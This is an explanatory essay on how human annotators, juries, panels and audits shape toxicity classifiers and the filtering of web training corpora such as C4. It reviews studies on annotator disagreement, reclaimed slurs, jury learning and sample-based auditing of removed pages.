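Meta's published error figure doesn't show what share of its removals were wrong. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced in a quarter. That total includes all the posts that nobody had any reason to remove. Even for 200 billion pieces, the figure would allow almost 200 million wrong removals. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If the systems that measure violations miss the same posts as the systems that remove them, the published figures could improve while those posts go unnoticed.

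The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has asked for more evidence. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, published days after the March announcement, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less distressing work for reviewers. They also warned that AI still handles sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and urged Meta to publish its test results. In October the Board opened an inquiry into how any company should use language models for moderation. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks the public how such systems compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, and how to audit them. The Board has had confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may be able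 to check claims that outsiders can't, but it is unclear how much of that evidence it will be able to publish.

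## Human annotators: who judges, by what instructions, and how their answers are combined

Toxicity classifiers learn from human labels, and researchers check written-policy models against similar labels. Those labels depend on who the annotators were, what question they answered, and how their differing answers were combined into a single label. Most of the research concerns posts and comments, and very little concerns web pages collected for training.

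### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

An annotator giving a personal opinion of the backhanded compliment might say it is too funny to be offensive. Under the rule "Flag remarks that insult people for where they live", the same annotator should flag it even if it is funny.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these descriptive and prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation works like an opinion survey, so it suits a researcher who wants to know how much people disagree. Prescriptive annotation suits a company that needs a model to apply its own content policy. Such policies can be very detailed. A whistleblower revealed in 2021 that Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages.

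Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general, but they want people who build datasets to pick one, which many haven't done. Annotators of one tweet dataset had 11 criteria for hate speech, including whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, and had to decide for themselves what was problematic. Such labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a rule.

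To measure the difference, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 crowdworkers in the UK and split them at random into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

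The annotators' average agreement of 73.9% is only slightly better than chance, because one answer was much more common than the other. The figures imply that people answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time. The agreement score is the annotators' improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, which is (0.739 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or about 0.2.

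Under the short definition, a post had to be abusive and aimed at a protected group or its members. The definition didn't improve agreement, and annotators who had it tended to split over the same posts as those giving their own opinion. Those with the definition seem to have relied on their own views even though they were asked whether the post met the definition.

Ordinary posts would probably produce more agreement, because the researchers had picked tweets that had split earlier annotators two to one. They also tested only one set of detailed guidelines, and others have worked less well. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites a study of German hate speech to note that low agreement is common even with detailed guidelines. It adds that labelling is harder when annotators have to distinguish hostility towards a group from criticism of a policy. In *What Majority Labels Hide*,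 Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) gave annotators of Arabic YouTube comments a definition of sexism, eight types with examples, and pairs of similar comments in which one was sexist and the other was not. The agreement score was 0.53.

High agreement between annotators doesn't show that a rule is good. Annotators told to flag every text containing "twink" would agree almost perfectly and repeat the C4 filter's mistake with the picnic sentence. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever writes the guidelines may ignore minority views if marginalised people have no part in writing them. Critics can at least read and object to written guidelines, which they can't do with the private opinions of three crowdworkers.

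A developer filtering training data needs a rule, because the filter has to keep or delete each page. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for moderation systems, which make the same choice. Before writing the rule, the developer could collect people's opinions on a few hundred texts, see where they disagree, and write it with those cases in mind.

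### Mistakes and real differences of opinion

Annotators may split because they hold different views, or only because one of them was tired. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two people with exactly the same views would also disagree with each other 25% of the time if each changed their answer that often when a yes-or-no question was repeated, and if their slips were independent.

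In the experiment with British crowdworkers, pairs of people giving their own opinion disagreed 26% of the time. Individuals answering inconsistently probably don't account for all of that disagreement, since crowdworkers recruited in the same way disagreed only 6% of the time when they had detailed guidelines. But in principle they could, and the researchers would have had to ask people the same question twice to be sure.

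Bazaid and Zubiaga showed their annotators some comments a second time, and the annotators changed their answers in 6.6% of cases. Two annotators of the same dialect disagreed on about 23% of comments. Most of that disagreement must therefore have come from stable differences between people, which more careful annotators wouldn't have removed, although the researchers repeated only 96 comments.

### Trained and untrained annotators

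In 2016 Zeerak Waseem compared how feminist activists and crowdworkers labelled the same set of tweets. According to *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), the set contained 6,909 tweets, 2,876 of them also in an earlier collection. The crowdworkers labelled more tweets as hate speech than the activists did, and classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better. The trained students who labelled news sentences for BABE also flagged fewer than crowdworkers did.

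People with more knowledge of the subject seem to flag less, perhaps because a rude word or a heated topic isn't enough to convince them. But expertise doesn't remove bias. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research that found similar biases in experts and crowdworkers labelling hate speech, and recommended better training for annotators. An earlier study led by Maarten Sap, which counted classifiers' mistakes on African American English, found that prompts designed to make annotators less biased against the dialect reduced their bias but didn't remove it.

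Activists also differ from crowdworkers in their politics, so Waseem's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. To do that, a researcher would have to take a group of similar people, train half of them, and compare the two halves.

### What annotators believe matters more than their race

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, such as one whose author says they don't like Black doctors. Five were everyday posts in African American English, and five contained swear words that weren't aimed at any group. The participants then answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard psychological scale that measures whether people deny racial inequality or resent minorities.

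The more strongly participants held these racist beliefs, the less offensive they found the prejudiced posts (a correlation of −0.51, which accounts for about 26% of the variation in ratings). People who thought that hate speech does serious harm found the posts more offensive (0.45), and conservatives found them less offensive (−0.37). Race made much less difference. Black participants gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white participants 3.59, a correlation of about 0.10.

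Black and white participants didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, although the researchers had expected them to. None of those posts contained a slur. In a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The gap in racism ratings was larger for posts that contained the reclaimed spelling of the N-word. People with more traditional values tended to rate swearing as more offensive, with a correlation of 0.25.

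These numbers come from a small set of posts and only American participants, and 85% of the larger group were white. The second study also found a much weaker link between racist beliefs and ratings of the prejudiced posts, perhaps because it measured each belief with a single question. But other research fits the general pattern. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did, and another in which telling a model about annotators' demographics did little to improve it.

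A developer who hires annotators of several races may therefore get less variety of opinion than expected. The alternative is to hire by belief. Sap and colleagues list Waseem's dataset among those whose creators selected annotators for their liberal views. Such annotators should label the prejudiced posts as racist, but people who don't share their views will have reason to call the labels partisan.

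Classifiers trained on annotators' labels may also learn the annotators' beliefs. On posts prejudiced against Black people, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17). Both correlations are weak and the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance, so this evidence is only suggestive.

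### Letting the affected group decide

If outsiders misjudge a reclaimed slur, the people it targets could judge it instead. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether those people agree with each other. They recruited 21 annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work on AI. The study covered three slurs, and each annotator judged 100 posts containing the one that targets their own group. Chance and Chang later used the same 300 posts to test moderation systems.

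The annotators agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. The overall agreement scores are roughly averages over seven questions, four of which appear in the table.

| Question | N-word | Slur for gay men | "Bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the word derogatory here? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| What kind of reclaimed use is this, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Should a moderation model report it if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
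| Should it report it if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Overall | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Some of the questions were harder than anything a moderator has to decide, such as whether a slur was used with pride or out of camaraderie. Several annotators said they couldn't distinguish the two. The questions about reporting are closer to a real decision, and their scores are mostly around 0.2.

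Nearly all the annotators may have wanted nearly all the posts in which outsiders used the N-word reported, even though the agreement score for those posts was −0.06. If 95% of all answers are "report it" and the exceptions fall at random, two annotators will give the same answer about 90% of the time, but the agreement score will be zero.

Interviews with seven annotators suggest several reasons for the disagreement. One interviewee, who is trans, didn't feel entitled to reclaim the slur for gay men and thought it belonged to gay men who aren't trans. So someone who counts as in-group for a word may not think of it as theirs. Interviewees who grew up outside the United States had often encountered other slurs first, or had heard "bitch" used mainly to keep women in their place. Both people interviewed about the N-word said their limits had changed as they moved between communities and learned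 more of the word's history.

Annotators also disagreed because tweets lacked context. For example, one annotator took a tweet saying that "bitches want a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, who has an album called *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense.

Chance and colleagues conclude that membership of the community isn't enough to produce reliable labels, and they don't claim that their annotators represent anyone else. The annotators received no training and all came from networks for AI researchers. Only six to nine people judged each slur, and more than 60% of those who first signed up never finished.

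The low agreement may be due as much to the instructions as to the slurs. The instructions asked annotators what they personally would want a model to report, which is descriptive annotation. Their agreement scores of around 0.2 match the 0.20 of the British crowdworkers who gave their own opinions. No outsiders judged the same 300 posts, so the study can't show whether in-group annotators agree with each other more or less than outsiders would.

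In-group annotators did recognise context that the Perspective classifier missed. Perspective gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the British slang word for a cigarette is also a slur. The annotators understood the slang, as any British reader would. They also recognised a quotation from a song by the rapper Noname. On average, Perspective's score for posts with the N-word differed by 0.42 from the share of annotators who wanted the post reported if its author was Black, but by only 0.14 if the author was an outsider. In effect, Perspective scored posts as if outsiders had written them all. The comparison is rough, because a Perspective score isn't a prediction of how many people would report a post.

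A vote among a few members of the group is an unreliable way to use this knowledge. If 60% of a community would report a post, most of five randomly chosen members will vote against reporting it about 32% of the time. It might be better to have the community help write the guidelines, including what to do when its members disagree, and to train annotators to apply them.

### One remark and ten labels

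Suppose ten people label the backhanded compliment. Four of them come from the side of town it mentions.

| | Offensive | Not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| From that side of town | 3 | 1 |
| From elsewhere | 1 | 5 |

The majority label is "not offensive", by six votes to four. A classifier trained on majority labels therefore learns from this remark as if all ten people had judged it not offensive, and the votes of the three people whom the remark most concerns have no effect on the classifier.

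*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined where such outvoting happens in HateXplain, a set of posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Disagreements over whether a post was hateful or offensive made up 42.6% of the total, compared with the 33% expected if disagreements were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels. Models were about 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on agreed ones, and none of three training methods closed the gap. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because when three annotators split two to one, one of them picked at random matches the majority only two thirds of the time.

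A soft label keeps the share of annotators who gave each answer, so the remark's label is 0.4. During training, the software compares this share, *s*, with the probability *q* that the model gives to "offensive", and calculates the loss:

−*s* log *q* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *q*)

The loss is smallest when *q* equals *s*, so the model learns to predict 0.4. With the majority label, *s* would be 0 and the model would learn to predict 0, as if no annotator had objected.

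The soft label records how many people objected but not who they were. It would still be 0.4 if the four objectors were scattered evenly across the town. It is also imprecise, since the share in a random sample of ten typically misses the true share by about 15 percentage points. Most datasets have three to five annotators per text, whereas Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views on each text takes dozens, if not hundreds.

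A modelled jury records who objected. Someone decides how many of the 12 seats go to people from that side of town, and a model predicts how each juror would vote. Suppose the predictions match the proportions in the table above, so three quarters of the jurors from that side of town object and one sixth of the others do. A verdict of "offensive" requires at least seven votes. Because the jurors are chosen at random within each group, two juries with the same composition can reach different verdicts.

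| Seats for people from that side of town | Average votes for "offensive" | Juries that would call it offensive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 12% |
| 6 | 5.5 | 23% |
| 8 | 6.7 | 56% |
| 12 | 9.0 | 95% |

Giving that group five seats roughly matches its share of the ten annotators and produces the same verdict as the majority label. Giving it eight seats changes the verdict, even though the annotators' judgements stay the same.

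### How jury learning works

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built such a system for toxic comments. They started from an existing dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Most of the 17,280 annotators rated about 20 comments, and the dataset records their gender, race, politics, age and education, among other things. If any rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators of the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time.

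The first step is to train a model that predicts how each annotator would rate a comment that none of them has seen, much as film recommendation software predicts how a particular viewer would rate a film. The model combines three lists of numbers, representing the comment's text, the individual annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to. The group list helps when an annotator has rated few comments, and the individual list lets the model learn how that person differs from others in the group.

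Next, the developer specifies the jury, for example six women and six men, with three jurors from each of four racial groups. The jury's makeup can depend on the topic, so that a comment about women's rights goes to a jury with more women. The software then fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit the description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings.

The software repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the 100 juries' averages as the verdict. With only three juries, averaging 0.8, 1.1 and 1.3, the median would be 1.1, and the comment would count as toxic because the threshold is 1. Taking the median limits the effect of large errors in the model's predictions for a few jurors, since they sit on only some of the juries. The developer also sees how many juries reached the opposite verdict, and the smallest change in the seats that would reverse the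 overall verdict. The modelled jurors never discuss the case, as jurors in a court would.

On comments held back for testing, the model's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which gives the same prediction for everyone, was off by 0.90. A version of the model given annotators' groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81. Group information therefore reduced the error by 0.09 points, and individual histories reduced it by a further 0.20. This fits the finding that people of the same race can rate posts very differently because of their beliefs.

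The improvement was largest for the annotators whose ratings the ordinary classifier had predicted least accurately. The average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators. Individual errors partly cancel out in a group, so when the researchers averaged the predictions for ten annotators of the same comment, the result was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for an ordinary classifier.

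### What the moderators' juries changed

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of communities on Discord, Reddit and similar platforms to design a jury for an imaginary social network. Each moderator looked at sample comments and then filled 12 seats by race, gender and political affiliation. The researchers analysed only 16 of the juries because two moderators had misunderstood the option "Other".

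The moderators chose juries that were much more diverse than the dataset's annotators. About 74% of the annotators behind a typical label are white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as large a share of people who aren't white, and 31.5 times as large a share of non-binary people. These juries reached a different verdict from an ordinary classifier on an average of 13.6% of comments. Verdicts were more likely to change on comments that people disagree about. Two annotators differed 46.4% of the time on the comments whose verdicts changed, and 37.2% of the time on the rest.

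The 13.6% combines the effects of changing the model and changing the mix of people. The researchers compared a new kind of model, using a varied jury, with an ordinary classifier trained on everyone's labels. Some verdicts might have changed even if the jury had mirrored the original annotators. Testing the jury model with the dataset's own mix of annotators would have separated the two effects.

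The test also doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. The network was imaginary, so no users could say whether they preferred the new verdicts. And a 31.5-fold increase is possible only because the dataset has so few non-binary annotators. A developer who reserves seats for them relies repeatedly on the predicted opinions of the same few people.

### Dissenters are harder to predict

Jury learning is supposed to represent dissenting annotators, so it matters whether a model can predict their ratings. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 methods of predicting individual annotators' ratings on 46 English datasets. For each annotator, they measured how often others disagreed with that annotator about the same text, and how far each method's predictions were from the annotator's ratings that it hadn't seen.

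The methods did worse on annotators who disagreed more with the others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the average squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared range of the rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, the squared range is 16, so the increase is 0.4. If a method's typical error was 0.8 points for an average annotator, it would be about 1.0 for one whose disagreement was one standard deviation higher.

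The number of ratings an annotator had given made no significant difference. Collecting more ratings from dissenters may therefore not solve the problem, although Lowmanstone and colleagues only compared annotators who had given different numbers of ratings and didn't test the effect of adding data. Some dissenters may also have been careless, and nobody can predict random answers. The researchers didn't test jury learning or any large language model, but the pattern held when they left out any one of their six families of methods.

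The low errors that Gordon and colleagues report for Black, Asian and Hispanic annotators don't rule out this problem. A model can be accurate for a group on average and still be wrong about members who disagree with most of their group. If it predicts votes for them that are too close to the majority view, a jury could have the intended mix of people but too little disagreement in its votes.

### Soft labels help with some comments and hurt with others

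Bazaid and Zubiaga compared majority labels, soft labels and models of individual annotators on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. The researchers trained two language models with each method, on each dialect separately and on all three dialects together, which gave eight comparisons for each method.

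The choice of method made no clear difference to how well the models predicted the majority's verdict. With soft labels, the predicted share of annotators who would call a comment sexist was closer to the actual share on contested comments in seven of the eight comparisons, but further from it on unanimous comments in six.

This can happen if all of a model's scores become less extreme. Suppose one comment has no votes for "sexist" and another has one out of three, and a model trained on majority labels gives both a score of 0.05. After training on soft labels, it gives both 0.20. Its error falls from 0.28 to 0.13 on the contested comment but rises from 0.05 to 0.20 on the unanimous one. The two comments still get the same score, so the model hasn't learned which one people disagree about.

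None of the models in the study could reliably pick out contested comments. The best had an AUC of 0.67, where 0.50 is guessing, and a simple program that only counted words reached about 0.60. A developer who used these models to send only the contested texts to people would miss many of them. Models of individual annotators did no better, and they had only three people per dialect to learn from.

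### Somebody still has to choose the jury

Of the moderators who designed juries, 13 out of 16 mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness, and 10 gave priority to the groups that the sample comments attacked. These aims can conflict. Equal representation gives a targeted minority a few of the 12 seats, while priority could give it most of them. That difference would be enough to reverse the verdict in the example of the backhanded compliment.

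The Arabic study shows how much can depend on the choice of annotators. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models that Bazaid and Zubiaga tested, labelled as sexist a comment telling a woman that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice. All three Egyptian annotators had said that it wasn't sexist. The model made 35 such mistakes over religious or moral advice to women, and in 23 of them the annotators had been unanimous. They count as mistakes because the annotators' majority defines the right answer. But each dialect had two men and one woman as annotators, all aged between 20 and 31, so the men could outvote the woman on what is sexist. A panel of women might have agreed with the model on some of these comments, or with the original annotators on all of them.

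Choosing jurors by race or gender is a weak method because these predict opinions poorly. Choosing them by belief is a problem because it would give the developer more control over the verdict. People with racist beliefs find prejudiced posts less offensive, so a developer who knows this can settle most cases in advance by deciding how many such people to include. Gordon and colleagues accept that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model.

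They also warn that a platform could blame the jury for its own decisions, and that the method needs private information about annotators, such as their sexual orientation, that might leak. To avoid hidden choices, they propose publishing the jury's composition and letting the people it affects object, much as lawyers in an American court can challenge the removal of a juror. They also suggest letting the public try other juries, so that someone whose comment was removed could see how many seats would have to change for it to stay.

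## Using human judgement on a corpus too large to read

C4 has 156 billion tokens, or roughly 117 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 7.8 million hours to read it, which is about 3,900 years of full-time work. Newer collections are far larger. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes an open one with 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, which would take about 750,000 years at the same rate. People therefore can't replace the filter by reading every page, but developers can choose where to use a limited amount of human reading.

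| What one person reads | Words | Full-time work |
|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 117 billion | 3,900 years |
| Everything that C4's word list removed | 31.5 billion | 1,050 years |
| One page in a hundred from C4 | 1.2 billion | 39 years |
| 2,400 of the removed pages | 2.5 million | 1 month |

### Choosing sources instead of pages

People can judge a website or a library once and accept everything in it. BigScience, a year-long research project with over a thousand participants, chose text this way to train a language model called BLOOM. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting collection, which has 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience held workshops with local research communities such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and participants catalogued 252 sources. They also suggested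 456 websites to widen the geographical range of the English, Spanish and Chinese text. Sources that people had selected and documented supplied 62% of the collection.

The participants chose sources without reading every page. If they had picked a gay club's website, the picnic sentence would have been included without a rule about "twink". But small sites were still at a disadvantage, because the project found usable pages from 539 websites and then dropped every site with less than 2 megabytes of text left after cleaning, or about 330,000 English words. Most clubs never publish that much.

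The chosen sources also supplied less text than the project's computing budget called for, so the project took the remaining 38% from OSCAR, a collection based on Common Crawl. English made up 30% of the finished collection. Speakers of a language can only suggest sources that someone has put online, and African languages other than Arabic came to 0.4 gigabytes, or about 0.03%.

Few developers have followed BigScience. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports lists human involvement in building the dataset for only three models: BLOOM, LaMDA and Phi-3.5. LaMDA's crowdworkers helped to build a set of questions and answers labelled for harm, but didn't choose sources.

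In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2019) argue that developers should work more like archivists. Developers often start with whatever is easy to download, whereas an archive starts with a mission statement that names the topics or groups whose records it will collect. Full-time curators then appraise the material in several rounds and record what they add and reject. If C4's developers had kept such records, its auditors wouldn't have had to rebuild the corpus to find out what the word list deleted. Jo and Gebru also recommend community archives, in which a group decides how others will see it, and consortia that share the cost.

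Archives have been biased too. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that archivists concentrated on governments and elites until the 1960s, when historians became more interested in ordinary people. A mission statement lets outsiders see and criticise what an archive has chosen to collect, but it doesn't make the choice fair. Appraising each document in a web corpus would also be far too slow, so curators would have to appraise sources instead.

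### Writing the rules with the people they affect

BigScience also asked native speakers to help set the rules for filtering the OSCAR text. Contributors wrote a list of flagged words for their own language. They aimed the list at pornographic spam, not at sex in general, and preferred missing some spam to deleting harmless pages. The filter removed a page only if flagged words made up too large a share of it, so a single match would not remove a long article. Native speakers then chose the cutoffs with a tool that showed the effect of each setting.

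A few people per language can set rules for millions of pages this way, but their mistakes also affect millions of pages. The full set of filters removed 5.2% of the Basque documents and 48.8% of the Bengali ones. The Bengali pages may have been worse, or the people who set the Bengali cutoffs may have been stricter.

Some recent projects ask people to rate a small sample of pages and then train a classifier to imitate them. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-C* (2025) describes one that covers 122 languages. According to Data Is Better Together's *FineWeb2-C Leaderboard*, 452 contributors have submitted 58,125 ratings, fewer than 500 per language on average. Contributors rate how educational a page is and can flag it as "problematic", which the dataset description, *fineweb c*, defines as malformed or in the wrong language. The project could add a question about offensiveness to the same form with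 little extra work. For another filter, described in *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), the raters were the researchers' colleagues, most of them with technical backgrounds. Colleagues are easy to recruit but poorly suited to judging which uses of slurs are friendly.

Working with annotators can show that a rule is impossible to apply. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), researchers talked with annotators who were labelling hostile language about autism. The annotators at first wanted separate labels for anti-autistic speech and ableist speech, which attacks disabled people more generally. They often disagreed about which label applied, as did the researchers, so the annotators proposed simpler labels. A developer writing the policy alone might have kept the distinction and blamed the annotators for disagreeing.

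A rule that suits one community may not suit another. Chance and colleagues found little agreement within communities about reclaimed slurs. They also looked at posts that discuss a slur. Annotators were more likely to change their decision about reporting such a post depending on whether its author was in-group when the slur was the N-word, and less likely when it was the slur for gay men. One exception for all posts that discuss a slur would therefore treat these two communities alike, even though their members seem to judge such posts differently.

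### Sending the difficult texts to people

A developer can let the filter decide the clear cases and ask people about the rest. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested this on online comments, using a simulated moderator who could review only a limited number. Sending the moderator the comments the model was least sure about worked better than sending those with the highest toxicity scores. A reviewer will usually confirm the filter's verdict on a comment that scores 0.99, but could easily overturn it on one that scores near the threshold.

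The simulated moderator had the right answers, but real people often disagree about difficult texts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain. The share in C4 is surely much lower, because most web pages have nothing to do with hate speech. Reading the contested pages once would take about 1,900 years of work at HateXplain's rate of disagreement, but 39 years if the rate were 1%. At $15 an hour, those 39 years would cost about $1.2 million. Three readers per page would cost $3.5 million, which a large developer could afford.

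This method misses mistakes the filter makes with high confidence. If a classifier gives the backhanded compliment a score of 0.03 and a drag queen's friendly tweet 0.97, no person will review either. A word list gives no measure of uncertainty, since a page either contains a listed word or doesn't.

Reviewers also need a way to say why a text is hard to judge. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators first label each sample alone, then flag any majority answers they disagree with, and finally discuss the flagged samples as a group. They record "No consensus" if they still disagree, and "Cannot say" if they agree that the sample can't be judged without more information, such as who is speaking.

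"Cannot say" and "No consensus" call for different remedies. A group might record "Cannot say" for the picnic sentence on its own, and the developer could then look for the rest of the page. The backhanded compliment might end in "No consensus" even if everyone knew who had said it to whom, and someone would then have to decide what the policy should be.

### Auditing what the filter removed

A random sample of the removed pages can reveal a filter's confident mistakes, because every page has the same chance of selection. Reviewers read the sample and count the pages that the filter should have kept. If the true share of such pages is *p* and the sample has *n* pages, the estimate will be within the following margin 95% of the time:

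1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A sample of 2,400 pages gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,400), or 2 percentage points, when the error rate is near one half, and a smaller margin at any other rate. The size of the corpus isn't in the formula, so 2,400 pages are enough whether the filter removed 30 million pages or 30 billion. For C4, reading them would take a month and cost about $2,500 at $15 an hour. The researchers who audited C4 read only 50 of the deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", so their finding that 36% of the "gay" pages were harmless has a margin of at least 13 points.

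An overall audit gives little information about a small group. Suppose 1% of the removed pages are about transgender people. A sample of 2,400 would contain about 24 of them, too few for a margin of error below about 20 points. Even if the filter were wrong about 60% of those pages, they would add only 0.6 points to the overall error rate. To get a margin of 2 points for this group, reviewers would need to read 2,400 pages about transgender people. Doing the same for each of the 22 terms in the C4 audit would mean reading 52,800 pages, or nearly two years of work.

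If 1% of pages are about a particular group, reviewers reading at random would have to read about 240,000 pages to find 2,400 about that group. Searching for words such as "transgender" is much quicker, but it misses pages by transgender people who never mention being transgender, and a filter may treat those pages differently from the ones the search finds.

Oepen and colleagues had native or fluent speakers of 23 languages check random samples of HPLT 3.0. The speakers read 348 documents per language on average and marked pornography, text in the wrong language, leftover menus and unnatural writing such as lists of search terms. They weren't asked to look for insults. For most languages, less than 2% of the documents contained pornography. The speakers checked only the finished collection, so the results don't show how much harmless text the filters had removed.

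The researchers estimated with 95% confidence that between 24% and 30% of the Czech documents were unnatural, but one annotator had marked 34% as unnatural and another only 1%. Such an interval allows for chance in which documents people read, but not for differences in how they judge them. Reading ten times as many documents would narrow the interval without settling which annotator was right. Auditors therefore need a shared rule for judging documents, and some of them should read the same ones so the developer can see how much their judgements differ.

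### Panels that give reasons

A vote shows that people disagree about a text, but not why. Members of a panel can discuss the text, unlike the simulated jurors in jury learning, and can publish their reasons for others to follow.

The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram post by an account about queer life in Arab culture. Each picture showed an Arabic word that people use to insult men they consider effeminate. The caption explained that the author didn't condone the words and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it, the fourth removed it and the fifth upheld the removal. A majority vote would have removed it. Meta couldn't explain the mistakes because its moderators don't record their reasons.

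Five members of the Board prepared the decision. They asked Meta 17 questions, commissioned research and spoke to organisations that work on gay and transgender rights. Meta's policy allows people to use slurs about themselves in an empowering way, or to quote them in order to condemn them. The Board had ruled in earlier cases that a user needn't state such a purpose if the context makes it clear. Here the user had stated it, so the Board called the removal a clear error. It also objected that Instagram had taken down the whole set of pictures because of words in some of them. C4's rule similarly deletes a whole page for one word.

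After the Board took up the case, Meta reviewed one of the slurs and dropped it from its list for Arabic, but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, the Arabic-speaking region of north-west Africa. The Board urged Meta to consult the minorities that slurs target in each country and to translate its English guidance for moderators.

The Board's decision came seven months after the post, and Meta had already restored the post because an employee happened to notice the mistake. No panel could give that much attention to even a tiny fraction of a corpus. A panel is useful for training data only if its reasons can be used to judge many similar texts.

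### Whether discussion and precedent help

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether guidelines from a discussion help other annotators agree. Crowdworkers rated the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages by marking a range of acceptable scores. A wide range meant a worker was unsure, and ranges that didn't overlap meant workers disagreed. Other workers then discussed the comments online in groups of two or three and proposed guidelines. Chen and Zhang merged these into five, including one that statements about policies rather than people aren't toxic. New workers were then shown the guidelines and rated the comments.

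The guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% on the tenth of comments where it had been highest, but made no significant difference over all 50 comments. Showing workers the previous comment worked better for uncertainty, reducing it by 25.7% on the tenth of comments that people had been least sure about.

These percentages are rough, because a tenth of 50 comments is only five. Comments chosen for unusually high disagreement also tend to show less of it when new people rate them, even if nothing else changes. But the workers who saw the previous comment were new too, and their disagreement on those comments didn't fall significantly, so the guidelines probably had some effect. Discussion can help far more when a question has a right answer. In *Cicero* (2018), discussion raised crowdworkers' accuracy on a word-association game from 66.7% to 98.8%.

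In a second experiment, *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared written rules with precedents. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 crowdworkers from two groups rated toxicity. Some participants worked from guidelines, while the others saw 15 similar past cases and marked those that applied. The outcomes of the marked cases determined the verdict.

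In four of the five groups, participants bound by precedents reached verdicts that matched the group's past decisions 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points more often than participants with written rules. Participants in those four groups who saw the same cases but could decide freely did no better than those with written rules. In the fifth group, a Reddit community that judges personal disputes, precedents helped only when members could decide freely.

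Accuracy here means agreement with earlier decisions. A community that had always removed reclaimed slurs would score well by continuing to remove them. Precedent makes decisions more consistent, so whoever decides the first cases strongly influences the later ones.

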